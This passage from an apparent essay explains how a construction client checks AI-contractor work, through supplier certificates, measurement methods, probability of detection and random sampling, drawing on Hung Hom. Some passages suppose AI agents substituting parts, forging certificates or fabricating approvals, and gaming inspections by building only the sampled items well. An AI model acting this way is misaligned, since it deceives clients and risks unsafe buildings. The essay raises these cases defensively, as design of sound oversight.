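An AI purchasing agent told to protect the schedule may order "equivalent" bolts if the specified ones are six weeks away, as human buyers do. The client should give the agent a closed list of approved products and suppliers for structural parts and treat anything else as a design change. The client's gatekeeper needs the same list to turn away any substitutes the checker misses.

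An agent may also accept a forged certificate, especially if its task is only to confirm that a document is attached. The officials who handled the netting at Wang Fuk Court did not do much better. Software can compare dates, heat numbers and quantities across thousands of certificates, and would probably detect an old certificate or one that the supplier had used twice, but it is much less likely to catch a careful forgery.

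If an order can't close without a mill or laboratory certificate, one of the contractor's agents may generate one with a convincing letterhead and plausible numbers, much as one of Anthropic's models made up a user's approval to delete something. The client should therefore ask the issuer to send its own copy, with the heat number, quantity, customer and results. The client should look up the issuer's contact details independently, because a forger can print a false telephone number on the certificate. If the client instead sent the contractor's copy and asked whether it was genuine, a busy clerk might just say yes.

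| What went wrong | Would asking the issuer reveal it? | Would testing samples reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forged or altered a certificate (Korean reactor parts, Wang Fuk Court) | Yes, if the issuer is honest | Only if the material is substandard |
| The manufacturer falsified its own results (Kobe Steel, Sapa) | No | Only if the sample comes from a bad batch |
| Good material was where inspectors take samples (Wang Fuk Court) | No | Only if the agent also samples the awkward places |
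| Counterfeits passed checks of size or material (Korean bearings) | Probably, if the client asks the real maker about serial numbers | Only if the test puts the part to work |

The same call to the supplier can establish how much material it delivered. If the released drawings for the hall require 800 tonnes of reinforcing steel and the approved mills confirm sales of only 700, then at least 100 tonnes are either missing from the building or came from another supplier. Delivery of the full 800 tonnes wouldn't prove that all of it went into the hall.

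A client can avoid much of this by buying critical materials itself. It then chooses the mill, receives the certificates directly and gives the AI contractor no chance to substitute anything before delivery. But the client becomes responsible for late or faulty deliveries, and the contractor will charge it if robots stand idle waiting for steel. Buying directly also doesn't protect the client from a manufacturer that falsifies its own results, so the client still has to test the materials. For the hall, the client should probably leave the paint to the contractor but buy the reinforcing bars, couplers and panel bolts itself, because they are easy to store and difficult or impossible to replace later.

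## Measuring what was built

A client that has tested the steel and watched the factory cast the wall panels still has to check what the robots built with them. The as-built drawings, which are meant to show the finished work, may be wrong. At Hung Hom, engineers checked the drawings by opening up the structure at 24 places where the upper slab met the underground walls. Hartmann and Hansford reported that the structure didn't match the drawings at eight of the 24 places.

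Inspectors can measure the structure instead of trusting the drawings, but they have to infer from the measurements whether it was built correctly. A radar unit, for example, picks up echoes, and an operator infers from them that there is a steel bar 50 millimetres down. The errors in this table are rough figures for trained operators with calibrated equipment, and they can be much larger on a difficult site.

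| Method | What it measures | What it can't show | Typical error | Damage to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanning | Distance to visible surfaces | Anything behind a surface | 2 to 6 mm | None |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Radio echoes from bars and voids | Grade of steel; bars in the shadow of other bars | 5 to 10 mm in the depth of a bar | None |
| Ultrasonic test of a weld | Sound echoes from cracks and gaps | Cracks lying edge-on to the beam | A few mm in the size of a flaw | None |
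| Ultrasonic test of a coupler | Position of the bar's end inside the sleeve | Strength of the joint | 3 mm at Hung Hom | None before the pour; afterwards someone has to break away the concrete first |
| Cross-hole sonic logging of a pile | Travel time of sound between tubes in the concrete | Concrete outside the ring of tubes; the ground below | Delays under about 10% are hard to interpret | None, but the tubes must go in before the pour |
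| Concrete cores | Strength and make-up of a drilled-out cylinder | Concrete anywhere else | Neighbouring cores can differ by 10% or more | A hole to fill, and sometimes a cut bar |
| Load test | Movement under a known load | The cause of the movement | About 0.1 mm in movement, a few percent in load | Usually none, unless the test goes on to failure |
| Commissioning tests | Temperature, flow, power and response time | Behaviour in conditions nobody tested | About 0.5°C; a few percent in flow | None if the equipment works |

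### Position and hidden steel

A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a room and works out the distance to each point from the returning light. This produces a cloud of millions of points, which a surveyor lays over the design model to see where the two differ. If the scanner is accurate to 3 millimetres and the surveyor can join scans from different positions to within 4, the combined error is typically

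√(3² + 4²) = 5 mm.

A scan can easily catch a wall panel 30 millimetres out of place, as long as the surveyor aligns it properly. Comparison software often offers a "best fit", which moves the whole scan until it matches the model as closely as possible. If the robots had set all 40 of the hypothetical hall's panels 30 millimetres too far east, the best fit would slide the scan 30 millimetres west and show almost no error. The client's surveyor should instead tie the scan to fixed marks in the ground that the contractor didn't set.

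MTR's *AR Technology Deployed at Kwu Tung Station* describes staff in Hong Kong using a tablet to overlay the design model on their view of the site. MTR presents this as a way to compare the two without manual measuring tools. The overlay is probably a quick way to spot a missing pipe, but it can be no more accurate than its alignment, so the client still needs measuring tools to check an acceptance criterion in millimetres.

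Ground-penetrating radar measures the depth of steel bars by sending a pulse of radio waves into the concrete and timing the echo from each bar. The depth is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of the wave, which depends on how wet the concrete is. In fairly dry concrete the speed is about 100 millimetres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so an echo after one nanosecond means a bar 50 millimetres down. In damp new concrete the speed might be only 87, so the same echo would mean a bar about 43 millimetres down. An operator who assumed dry concrete would then pass a wall that is 7 millimetres short of the hall's 50-millimetre minimum cover. The operator can find the right speed for that pour by drilling down to one bar and measuring its depth with a ruler.

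Radar works best on the first layer of steel, because those bars reflect much of the signal and can make a second layer hard to see. It also can't show how far a bar extends into a coupler. The engineering experts at the Hung Hom inquiry agreed that radar was "inaccurate, time consuming and inappropriate" there, since crews had to open up the concrete anyway. Radar would be more useful for the hall, as a quick check of bar spacing and cover in slabs that don't otherwise need to be opened up.

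### Inside the concrete

So that a bored pile can be logged, the contractor ties steel tubes, typically four, to the reinforcing cage before the pour. Some days later, a tester fills the tubes with water, lowers a sound transmitter down one and a receiver down another, and pulls both up together, recording how long the sound takes to cross. Four tubes give six pairs, so the tester gets six vertical slices through the pile.

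Sound travels through good concrete at about 4,000 metres per second and crosses a 600-millimetre gap in 150 microseconds. Suppose 100 millimetres of that path is mud that fell in during the pour, where sound travels at 1,500 metres per second. The crossing now takes

500 ÷ 4,000 + 100 ÷ 1,500 (in mm and m/s) ≈ 0.192 milliseconds, or 192 microseconds,

which is 28% longer and hard to miss. A small lump of mud may not show up, because the sound can go round it. Mud outside the ring of tubes won't show up either, and that is where it would expose the steel to groundwater.

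Drilling a core is a cruder but more direct check. A hollow drill cuts a cylinder from the structure itself, unlike a test cylinder, and anyone can see whether it contains solid concrete before a laboratory crushes it. But a core shows the condition of only one spot. Engineers use radar to choose a spot without steel, though drills still sometimes hit reinforcing bars.

Laser scanning and coring at Hung Hom found about 1,750 cubic metres of voids, roughly a quarter of the volume that the builders should have filled. Neither method alone could have given a reliable figure. A scanner can map an empty space once there is a way in, but it can't measure through concrete. A core can reach material that the scanner can't, but one core through solid fill is no evidence about the fill five metres away. The client for the hall could also compare the concrete delivered for each pour with the volume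 in the drawings, since a 15% shortfall probably means there is a void.

Smaller voids are common. In another part of the Hung Hom investigation, inspectors found honeycombing, meaning the concrete had gaps where the mix didn't flow around the bars. It was less than 50 millimetres deep in about 12% of the inspected area and between 50 and 350 millimetres deep in a further 7%. The experts weren't alarmed, because crews could repair it, but a surface scan of the finished concrete would have measured the depth of only the visible gaps.

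### Tests under load

A load test comes closest to measuring what the client wants to know. For the 3,000 kN test on the hall's piles, the jack must push against something, such as a platform loaded with 300 tonnes of weights, so testing all 120 piles would take a very long time.

Load tests suit piles better than thick slabs. At Hung Hom, the government had accepted a plan that included a load test of the station, but all the experts advised against the test. The slabs were so thick that their movement would have been almost undetectable. They had also already carried their heaviest loads during construction, before the lower slab was in place to brace the walls, and trains and passengers would add less than 10%. The station would have passed without the test showing anything about the couplers.

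Commissioning tests do the same job for machinery. In the hall's four-hour cooling test, suppose the heaters draw 2,000 kilowatts and the cooling water flows at 80 litres per second, warming by 6°C on its way through. Heating a litre of water by one degree takes about 4.19 kilojoules, so the water is removing

80 × 4.19 × 6 ≈ 2,010 kilowatts,

which agrees with the heaters. If the water were removing only 1,500 kilowatts, the air might still stay below the 27°C limit for the first hour because the cold concrete floor was soaking up the rest. Once the floor had warmed up, the temperature would climb. This is why the test should run for the full four hours, and why the client should measure the heat as well as the air.

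Chillers release heat outdoors, which is easier in cold weather, so a client that takes over the hall in winter should also keep the right to repeat the test in summer.

### Probability of detection

Even a well-chosen method finds only some of the flaws of a given kind. Engineers call the share it finds the method's probability of detection, which depends on the size of the flaw. An ultrasonic test might find 20% of cracks that are 2 millimetres long, 60% at 5 millimetres and 95% at 15 millimetres. A seller who quotes a "detection limit" of 2 millimetres may mean only that the instrument once found a crack that small.

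Measuring a detection rate requires specimens with known flaws. A tester who finds 29 flaws out of 29 has good evidence that the detection rate is at least 90%, because a method with a 90% rate would find all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Finding five out of five is much weaker evidence, because a method with a 60% rate would do that about once in 13 tries.

The client needs to know what share of flaws a method catches to interpret its results. If inspectors find six bad welds with a method that catches 60% of them, the best guess is that there were ten and the inspectors missed four. The test specimens also have to include plenty of sound welds to show how often the method flags good work, since a method that flagged every weld would catch all the bad ones.

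Engineers can disagree about whether a part that an inspection didn't find is actually missing. At Hung Hom, some openings didn't show the vertical bars that should tie the upper and lower steel together. James Lau, the government's expert, assumed that the crew had left the bars out in those places. The other three experts thought it wrong to disregard all the bars on that basis. A known probability of detection wouldn't have settled the argument, but the experts could have debated a specific figure.

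### How well inspectors see

The cheapest method is visual inspection. The best-known test of how well it works is the US Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), the agency's first comprehensive study of bridge inspection since national standards began in 1971. In the study, 49 working inspectors from 25 state agencies visited seven bridges and were given ten tasks, with the same instructions and tools.

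In routine inspections, inspectors rated the condition of each main part of a bridge from 0 to 9. The same part could receive as many as five different ratings. The Federal Highway Administration estimated that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two.

In the more telling task, 44 inspectors closely examined part of one steel bridge from a lift. They had up to two hours and took 64 minutes on average, though one finished in six minutes. Three bolts were loose, with their nuts at least 4 millimetres off the plate. The inspectors had 128 chances in total to find a loose bolt, and they found one 31 times, or 24%.

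The inspectors did much worse on welds. Seven places had marks that looked like cracks, and the inspectors reported them in 12 of 304 chances, or 3.9%. The marks were probably not cracks, because none responded when the researchers later tested them with dye and magnetic particles. The 3.9% is therefore the rate at which inspectors noticed a crack-like mark and thought it worth reporting, although people often quote it as the rate at which they find cracks. The 24% figure for bolts is a better guide to how often inspectors find real defects, because the bolts were certainly loose.

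False alarms were rare, at about 0.5% for bolts and 0.6% for welds. Inspectors who found loose bolts spent an average of 78 minutes, compared with 43 for those who reported no defects. Only 58% of inspectors used a torch. The study can't prove that more time would have helped the faster inspectors, but a client should be suspicious of a clean report from a 20-minute inspection.

In another task, 22 teams dragged chains across a concrete deck and listened for the hollow sound that indicates separated layers. About 19% of the deck had separated, and only five teams' estimates were within five percentage points of that figure. The study made the task harder by not letting teams mark the deck and by giving them recording sheets without a grid.

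Adding a second inspector helps less than it would if the two inspectors' chances of finding a loose bolt were independent. With independent chances of 24% each, at least one of them would find it 42% of the time. The real figure is lower because some bolts are harder to see than others, and both inspectors are likely to miss those, such as a bolt behind a bracket. One of the three bolts was easier to see, and 32% of inspectors found it, compared with about 20% for the others.

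### Drones and AI image inspection

Drones can carry cameras close to parts of a structure that are hard to reach. In tests that Caltrans, California's transport department, described in November 2025, a drone flew itself to planned viewpoints around bridges while a person handled take-off and landing and told it when to move on. Its photographs closely matched the planned views. This is useful evidence that the camera pointed at the right places, but not that anyone would spot a crack in the pictures.

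Hairline cracks are harder to see in photographs taken from farther away. A pilot study for the Iowa Department of Transportation photographed two fairly new bridges from 15, 35 and 40 feet to see whether such cracks would show up. With the same lens, a pixel at 40 feet covers 2.7 times the width it covers at 15 feet. A contractor that flies higher to finish sooner could therefore produce a complete set of photographs that doesn't show the cracks.

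People also overlook things that are on the screen. *Automated Gaze-based Behavioral Segmentation and Temporal Representation for Bridge Inspection* (2026) tracked where eight people looked as they searched a bridge for defects in a 3D environment. Each person recorded 13 to 18 defects, but their gaze had landed on 17 to 23. They may have looked at some defects without recognising them, or recognised them and not bothered to document them. The numbers are only a rough indication because the group was small and its members' experience varied widely.

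Researchers have started to test AI by the same standard as other instruments. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) uses probability of detection to assess software for detecting cracks in images. This measure is more useful to a client than a general accuracy score, which can be high simply because most photographs show sound steel.

For the hall, the client needs the rate for the whole chain. Suppose the drone photographs 95% of the flaws clearly, the software flags 90% of those, and the person reviewing the flags confirms 90% of the real ones. The system then finds

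0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 77%

of the flaws, although each step looks good by itself. The last step may be worse than it seems. Samsami reviews four decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, and notes that the effect is stronger when checking takes effort. A partial remedy is to have the reviewer judge a random batch of photographs before seeing the software's verdict, including some that it marked as clean.

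Samsami found that American bridge rules still require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take part throughout the inspection, and that they don't mention drones or AI. The rules don't apply to a data-centre hall, but the client could copy the team leader requirement.

### Three millimetres at Hung Hom

The Hung Hom investigators exposed couplers at randomly chosen places and used a phased-array ultrasonic probe to measure how far the bars went into them. The supplier's standard was at least 40 millimetres of bar inside the coupler.

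The first ultrasonic readings were unreliable. When testers cut out some of the bars and measured them directly, the results differed greatly from the readings, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Opening-up investigation in second stage of holistic assessment strategy* (2019). MTRCL improved the method and tested it in laboratories and on site until every direct measurement fell within 3 millimetres of the ultrasonic one. It then resumed testing, including on exposed couplers it had already tested. Testers never got a valid result for 18 of 201 couplers.

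Because of the 3-millimetre tolerance, the investigators accepted any reading of at least 37 millimetres as a probable 40. This gives the builder the benefit of the doubt, since a reading of 37 could come from a bar anywhere from 34 to 40 millimetres in. The South China Morning Post reported an early reading of 36.36, which failed. Even allowing for the full 3-millimetre error, that bar was at most 39.36 millimetres in.

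The client can work out how often each kind of mistake will happen. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and about 95% of readings fall within 3 millimetres of the true value, so the standard deviation is about 1.5 millimetres. The table gives the chance that a coupler passes under three possible limits.

| True depth of the bar | Passes if the limit is 37 mm | Passes if the limit is 40 mm | Passes if the limit is 43 mm |
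|---|---|---|---|
| 34 mm (too short) | 2% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 37 mm (too short) | 50% | 2% | Almost never |
| 38 mm (too short) | 75% | 9% | Almost never |
| 40 mm (just enough) | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 43 mm (enough) | Almost always | 98% | 50% |

If all 2,000 couplers in the hall were exactly 40 millimetres deep, a limit of 37 millimetres would wrongly fail about 45 of them, compared with 1,000 for a limit of 40. The lower limit reduces wrong failures, but it could also hide a systematic error. If a wrong setting had left every bar at 38 millimetres, about 1,500 of the 2,000 would still pass, and the client might attribute the other 500 or so to chance.

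Keeping the readings as well as the verdicts solves this problem. With 100 readings, the random errors largely cancel, and the average is accurate to within about 0.3 millimetres, so an average of 38 millimetres would expose the wrong setting. Averaging doesn't help if the instrument itself reads 2 millimetres high every time, so the client should also test it on a few couplers of known depth on each day of use.

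The choice of limit mattered more than the instrument. At one stage, the government judged that 41% of the installations fell short of a 37-millimetre limit. The South China Morning Post's *Hung Hom station remains safe despite defective platform steel bars* reported that Nick Southward, Leighton's expert, believed 26 millimetres was enough for safety, and that only two of the 75 samples checked by then had failed that standard. Southward and two other experts later agreed on 32 millimetres, or seven threads. Lau wanted only fully screwed-in bars to count, because he thought a partly engaged joint could stretch and crack the concrete around it. In the final count, which used the 37-millimetre limit and a rule on exposed threads, 48 of 183 couplers were defective. The engineers then treated every defective coupler as having no strength, which most of the experts considered much too harsh.

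The supplier's manual allowed no more than two exposed threads, but fixers and inspectors working underground by artificial light found it hard to tell two from three. Even a correct count didn't guarantee that the two bars met in the middle of the sleeve, as some of the supplier's instructions required. The client for the hall should ask the design checker to decide which depth the joint needs before anyone takes a reading.

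### Choosing methods in pairs

If two methods each miss 20% of bad couplers, together they should miss only 4%, provided their errors are independent. Two laser scans tied to the same wrong survey mark will agree even though both are wrong, and so will two ultrasonic probes calibrated on the same faulty block.

A good pair of measurements uses different equipment and different operators to measure different physical quantities. Pairing also protects against cheating, because someone who alters the data from one instrument would have to produce a matching false result from another that works on a different principle.

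For the hall's piles, the client should pair sonic logging with load tests. Under a 3,000 kN test load, the concrete in a pile 900 millimetres across carries less than 5 newtons per square millimetre, and its strength is 40. The pile would still carry that load if mud had replaced half its cross-section, so a load test could easily miss the damage. Sonic logging would probably find it, but would miss loose debris under the base of the pile. A load test may find the debris, because the pile sinks as the debris compresses.

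All 120 piles should have tubes, and the client should wait until the piles are in the ground before choosing which ones to load-test. The client's tester should also drop a weighted tape down each tube, the cheapest way to check that the cage goes as deep as the drawings show.

The best pair of checks for the couplers is an inspector's mark 40 millimetres from the end of the bar and an ultrasonic probe, both used before the pour. Someone could defeat the mark by cutting 12 millimetres off the end of the bar after the inspector had marked it. The mark would still line up with the sleeve, but the bar would be only 28 millimetres in, and the probe would detect that its end was in the wrong place. If the probe were out of adjustment and read 5 millimetres high, the mark would reveal the error.

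Testing at this stage also avoids the worst part of the Hung Hom investigation, where crews had to break away concrete to reach each coupler and the overhead openings endangered the people working below. Neither method would detect a sleeve made of weak steel, so the laboratory still has to pull some complete joints apart.

### What no test at handover can show

Some properties take years to appear. Steel in concrete usually stays free of rust because the concrete around it is alkaline, but carbon dioxide from the air slowly works its way in and neutralises it. The affected depth grows roughly with the square root of time. If it reaches 4 millimetres after one year, it will reach steel with 50 millimetres of cover after

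(50 ÷ 4)² ≈ 156 years,

and steel with 25 millimetres of cover after only 39. The client can measure the cover at handover, and should, because halving it cuts the time by three-quarters. But the 4 millimetres is a prediction that depends on the concrete, the damp and the next century's air. Salt can start rust much sooner.

The same goes for a foundation that settles slowly into clay, a sealant that hardens in sunlight, or a pump bearing that should last ten years. Laboratories can speed up ageing with heat, salt spray or constant vibration. These tests help compare two products but give only a rough idea of how many years either will last. A control system can also pass every test and then fail under a combination of events that nobody thought to try.

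Hartmann and Hansford first recommended fitting Hung Hom station with fibre-optic or similar sensors to detect movement after it opened. The experts persuaded them that such sensitive instruments might set off false alarms, so they settled for regular visual inspections of the most heavily stressed areas, perhaps for five years of the station's 120-year design life.

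## Deciding how many items to test and which

An inspector might need ten minutes to measure one coupler before a pour, using both a mark on the bar and an ultrasonic probe. Measuring all 2,000 in the hypothetical hall would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. A client could do that, but it couldn't load-test every pile, and pulling every joint apart in a laboratory would destroy them all. So it has to test some items and draw a conclusion about the rest. The number it needs to test depends mainly on the smallest number of defects it wants to be sure of catching.

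### The chance of finding a defect

Suppose that two couplers out of ten are bad and an inspector tests three at random. The first is sound with probability 8/10. If it is, the second is sound with probability 7/9, and then the third with probability 6/8. The inspector misses both bad couplers with probability

8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 ≈ 47%,

and so finds at least one with probability 53%. In general, if D of N items are defective and the inspector tests n of them, the chance of finding at least one defect is

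P = 1 − (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

This calculation has one factor for each test, which is tedious with 143 tests. It is quicker to use one factor for each defect. The first bad coupler has a 7/10 chance of being among the seven that the inspector didn't test. If it is, the second has a 6/9 chance of being among the other six. Multiplying these again gives a 47% chance of missing both.

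Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, used this shortcut to help election officials decide how many precincts to recount by hand. They replaced the factors with a single average and solved for the number of tests:

n ≈ (1 − (1 − P)^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2), rounded up.

A proof shows that the formula never gives too few tests. In a comparison with exact answers for up to 10,000 items, it gave at most one test more than necessary.

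If 40 of the hall's 2,000 couplers are bad and the client wants a 95% chance of finding at least one, then 0.05^(1/40) is about 0.928, and

n ≈ 0.0722 × 1,980.5 ≈ 143.

The last column of the table is for a test that recognises only 80% of the bad couplers it examines.

| Bad couplers among 2,000 | Tests needed if the test never misses | Tests needed if it catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29 | 36 |
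| 40 | 143 | About 180 |
| 5 | About 900 | About 1,130 |
| 1 | 1,900 | Testing all 2,000 isn't enough |

For the same percentage of defects, the number of tests needed depends little on the total number of items. If 2% are bad, the client needs 143 tests for 2,000 couplers and 148 for 20,000. Small groups need a larger share tested, and to detect a 2% defect rate among 200 couplers, the client needs to test 105, more than half.

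A contract that requires testing 5% of everything therefore gives very uneven protection. If 5% of each type of item is bad, testing 100 of the 2,000 couplers finds at least one bad coupler more than 99% of the time, but testing six of the 120 piles finds a bad pile only 27% of the time. Aslam and colleagues make the same criticism of laws that require recounting a fixed share of precincts. For mental arithmetic, they suggest the "rule of three", which means testing enough items to find three defects on average. With 40 bad couplers in 2,000, that means 150 tests, close to the exact answer.

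The 95% means that if 40 or more couplers were bad, a sample of 143 would include at least one of them at least 95% of the time. It isn't the probability that the whole hall is sound after a clean sample. Finding a bad coupler gives the client a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that there are 40, because the sample would include a bad one about half the time even if the hall had only ten.

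The client also shouldn't let the contractor fix the bad couplers in a sample and keep drawing new samples until one has none. If 40 bad couplers remained each time, allowing up to three samples would raise the chance of passing from 5% to 14%.

### Imperfect tests and items to test in full

If a test recognises a defect with probability q, a bad coupler is caught only if the inspector both picks it and recognises it. The chance of missing all D defects is then roughly

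(1 − q × n/N)^D.

If a test catches a bad coupler only 80% of the time (q = 80%), the 143 tests that gave a 95% chance of finding at least one of 40 bad couplers now give about 91%. Raising the number of tests to 180 restores the 95% chance. If only one coupler is bad, the chance of finding it can't exceed 80%, even if the inspector tests all 2,000. To do better, the client would have to add a second, independent kind of test.

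These are approximations, and for small groups a computer should do the exact calculation. *Comparison sample size calculation algorithms* (1997) points out that engineers usually choose between two approximations, and can't always tell which one applies until they have worked out the sample size.

The design checker should set D for each group of items at the smallest number of bad ones that would put anyone in danger or stop the hall from working. Where D is one, sampling saves almost nothing. Suppose the checker marks 200 of the couplers, at the feet of the main columns, as ones that must not fail. A 95% chance of catching a single bad one takes 190 tests, so the inspector might as well test all 200. If the building could tolerate up to 39 bad couplers among the remaining 1,800, a random sample of 129 would be enough. That makes 329 tests instead of 2,000, and all the untested couplers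 are in the less critical group.

By the same reasoning, the client should check all 160 bolts on the wall panels and use sonic logging on all 120 piles. If six piles were bad, load tests on ten randomly chosen piles would include at least one of them only 41% of the time. Load tests are still useful for finding a problem that affects many piles, such as ground softer than the design assumed.

### The sample at Hung Hom

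The investigators at Hung Hom station had to choose their sample after the concrete had set. According to the University of Hong Kong's *HKU statisticians assist in the random selection of inspection locations*, the statistician Lam Kwok Fai designed a sample of 28 random locations with three couplers at each, 84 in all. Hartmann and Hansford report that the plan called for at least 84 couplers in each of the station's two slabs. The police and the highways department sent people to watch the work.

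Lam explained in advance what different results would mean. If none of the 84 couplers was defective, the 95% upper bound on the true defect rate would be 3.5%. One defect would raise the bound to 5.5%, and ten would raise it to nearly 20%. Each bound is the highest defect rate that would still produce that few or fewer defective couplers at least 5% of the time.

The results were much worse than any of those cases. The upper slab gave 90 valid measurements and the lower slab 93, and 48 of the 183 couplers were defective. The investigators calculated upper bounds of 36.6% for the upper slab and 33.2% for the lower one. These bounds fit 25 defects in the upper slab and 23 in the lower, which add up to 48. For the upper slab,

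Σ C(90, k) × 0.366^k × 0.634^(90 − k) ≈ 0.05, summed from k = 0 to 25.

C(90, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 90 couplers are defective. If 36.6% of all the couplers in the slab were defective, a random 90 would include 25 or fewer defective ones only about 5% of the time. This upper bound on the defect rate would have been 35.4% with 24 defects and 37.8% with 26. The same sum for 23 defects out of 93 gives 33.2%.

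The engineers then reduced the assumed strength of the joints by these percentages. This was cautious, because only 27.8% of the sampled couplers in the upper slab and 24.7% in the lower slab had failed.

The binomial formula used for the bounds assumes each coupler is an independent random draw, but couplers at one location probably shared a crew, a shift and a batch of bars. If three neighbours are usually all good or all bad, checking the second and third adds little information. If the 90 measurements were therefore only as informative as 45 independent ones, the upper slab's bound would rise to about 41%. Grouping the couplers made sense at Hung Hom because each opening was slow and dangerous. Before a pour, an inspector can reach any coupler, so the client for the hall should select couplers individually rather than in groups.

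### The capping beam and the unopened area

Some of the station's walls had a concrete capping beam along the top. There, the couplers sat inside the slab instead of at the edge of the wall, so a bar went into the sleeve from each side and either connection could be bad. The investigators had measured only the slab side. When they reviewed the results, they decided to count the beam side as well, though they had only a small sample from it. Their formula gave a strength reduction of 68.3%.

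The reduction for a two-sided joint has to be larger, because the joint works only if both sides do. If each side had a defect rate of 36.6%, and the sides failed independently, then

1 − 0.634 × 0.634 ≈ 60%

of the joints would be bad. The investigators' higher figure is what comes out if the rate on the beam side is 50%, which would be a plausible upper bound for such a small sample.

The investigators also applied the 68.3% to the station's Area A, where nobody had opened anything up, assuming the workmanship was similar. This mattered, since Area A was the only place where they recommended strengthening because of the couplers. They proposed drilling in new bars and thickening the slab along about 65 metres. The assumption may have been right, but a random sample provides no evidence about a place that had no chance of being in it. If the client for the hall can't reach some of the couplers,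 it should record them as untested and let the design checker decide what to assume.

### What counts as a failure

Much of the argument over these percentages was about engineering. Only ten of the 48 defective couplers had bars that somebody had cut short or hadn't screwed in at all. The other 38 failed on depth or exposed threads, but the calculation treated them as worthless too. If only those ten had counted as failures, the upper bound for both slabs together would have been about 9%.

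MTRCL objected that workmanship and structural safety were different. According to a Hong Kong Government statement, it cited information from the coupler supplier that six full threads were enough for the design strength. Mike Glover, MTRCL's engineering expert, used calculations by the firm Arup to argue for much higher pass rates of 88% for an ordinary joint and 77% (88% squared) for a two-sided one.

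| | Share of ordinary joints assumed bad | Share of capping-beam joints assumed bad |
|---|---|---|
| The official investigation | 36.6% (upper slab), 33.2% (lower slab) | 68.3% |
| Glover, using Arup's calculations | 12% | 23% |

Guosheng Yin, a statistician who gave evidence for the government, and Barrie Wells, who gave evidence for Leighton, also had several fundamental disagreements about the statistics. Hartmann and Hansford didn't choose between the two sets of figures. They relied on the agreement of all the experts and all three parties that the station would be safe after strengthening, and said that an in-depth assessment of the strengthening had never been part of their mandate. That was enough to let the station open, but it didn't settle whether the extra work had been necessary.

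The investigators may also have been sampling the wrong couplers. In December 2018, during the work, five engineering experts advised against opening up any more of the underside of the upper slab. Where that slab meets the walls, its lower part is always compressed, so in their view the couplers there added little strength. They wanted the investigators to look at the top of the east wall, where the joints are under tension and the drawings needed checking. A random sample of all the couplers is useful for estimating the builder's average workmanship, but it gives only indirect evidence of whether the structure is safe.

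The client for the hall can avoid most of this dispute by agreeing with the contractor, before anyone draws a sample, on which couplers belong to the group, what counts as a defect, how much strength a partly engaged bar keeps, and whether the engineers will use the observed defect rate or its upper bound. Agreement will be harder afterwards because each side will know which answer suits it.

### Choosing items the builder can't predict

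The formula works only if every coupler has the same chance of selection and the builder can't tell which ones the client will pick. An AI contractor that knew the 143 couplers in advance could make those perfectly and neglect the other 1,857. Even without the full list, it could exploit a pattern in the sampling. If inspectors sample only during the day, the night shift's work has no chance of selection, and a system that adjusts its effort to whatever gets checked could learn this from a few weeks of inspection records. Similarly, samples of the good netting at the base of the scaffolding at Wang Fuk Court would not have represented the rest of the netting.

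The client should draw the sample after the robots have finished the steel and before the concrete covers it. Drawing it earlier gives the contractor a chance to prepare, while drawing it later means opening up the concrete for every measurement. The Federal Highway Administration's *Use of Contractor Test Results in the Acceptance Decision* (2004) calls for similar secrecy even when the contractor's workers help take a check sample. A state representative directs them and takes possession of the sample at once.

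To choose which of the hall's couplers to test, the client can number them on its own copy of the drawings before the pour, so that nobody can renumber them later. If there are 100, the inspector rolls two ten-sided dice beside the finished steel to get each number from 00 to 99, ignoring repeats. A contractor's agent can't predict the dice, but it may be able to predict the output of a computer program that generates "random" numbers from a known starting value, such as the time of day. For a remote draw, the client can name a future public lottery in advance and turn the winning numbers into coupler numbers by a published rule. The contractor can then confirm that the client didn't single out particular couplers, as long as the lottery takes place after the steel is finished.

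### Dividing the work into groups

The client should also stratify the sample, which means dividing the couplers into groups and drawing from each. Sampling eight from every pour of 100 gives 160 tests. If 40 couplers are bad and all in one pour, the eight tests in that pour find at least one 98.6% of the time, compared with 96.6% for 160 tests drawn at random from the whole hall. If the bad couplers are spread evenly over the pours, the two methods do about equally well.

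An AI contractor's work can usefully be grouped by location, shift and software version. Suppose a new version of the control program ran for one evening and tightened 20 couplers before someone replaced it. A random sample of 160 drawn without grouping would miss all 20 almost one time in five. Lower layers of bars are also worth grouping separately, because bad work at Hung Hom was hardest to see there. Aslam and colleagues, who had to allow for a proposed law requiring election audits to include at least one precinct from every county, recommend drawing one item from each group first and then sampling the rest at random. Drawing the random sample first can add many extra tests to cover the groups it missed.

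The client can mark locations on its own drawings, but it probably has to take the shift and the software version from the contractor's logs. A mistake in the logs would put couplers in the wrong groups, so part of the sample should come from the whole pour, regardless of how the logs group the couplers. Inspectors can add any coupler that looks suspicious, but they should keep those results separate because including them would exaggerate the defect rate.

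Eight tests per pour are enough to judge the hall as a whole but too few to judge any single pour. The client decides on one pour at a time, and by the time a pattern appears in the combined results, the earlier couplers are under concrete. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad coupler when ten of the 100 in a pour are bad, the inspector must test 25. Doing this for every pour would take 500 tests. A reasonable compromise is to test 25 in each of the first few pours, drop to eight if the results are good and steady, and return to 25 after any change to the robots or their software.

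### Common faults and single defects

Random sampling is best at finding faults that many items share. Even if the robots use the wrong torque setting only on the night shift, and that shift tightened a third of the couplers, ten random tests have about a 98% chance of including at least one of its couplers. Human crews rarely make such uniform errors, so robots' work is easier to check in this respect.

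If only one coupler is bad, by contrast, a sample of 143 has a 7% chance of including it, and increasing the sample to 500 would raise that chance only to 25%. Aslam and colleagues assume that someone who wants to escape detection will tamper with as few items as the purpose requires. In a building, one bad joint at the foot of the right column might be enough, and so might one hidden device in a wall. The client should therefore test every coupler at the feet of the main columns, even if every random sample so far has been clean.

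### Comparing the contractor's results with the client's

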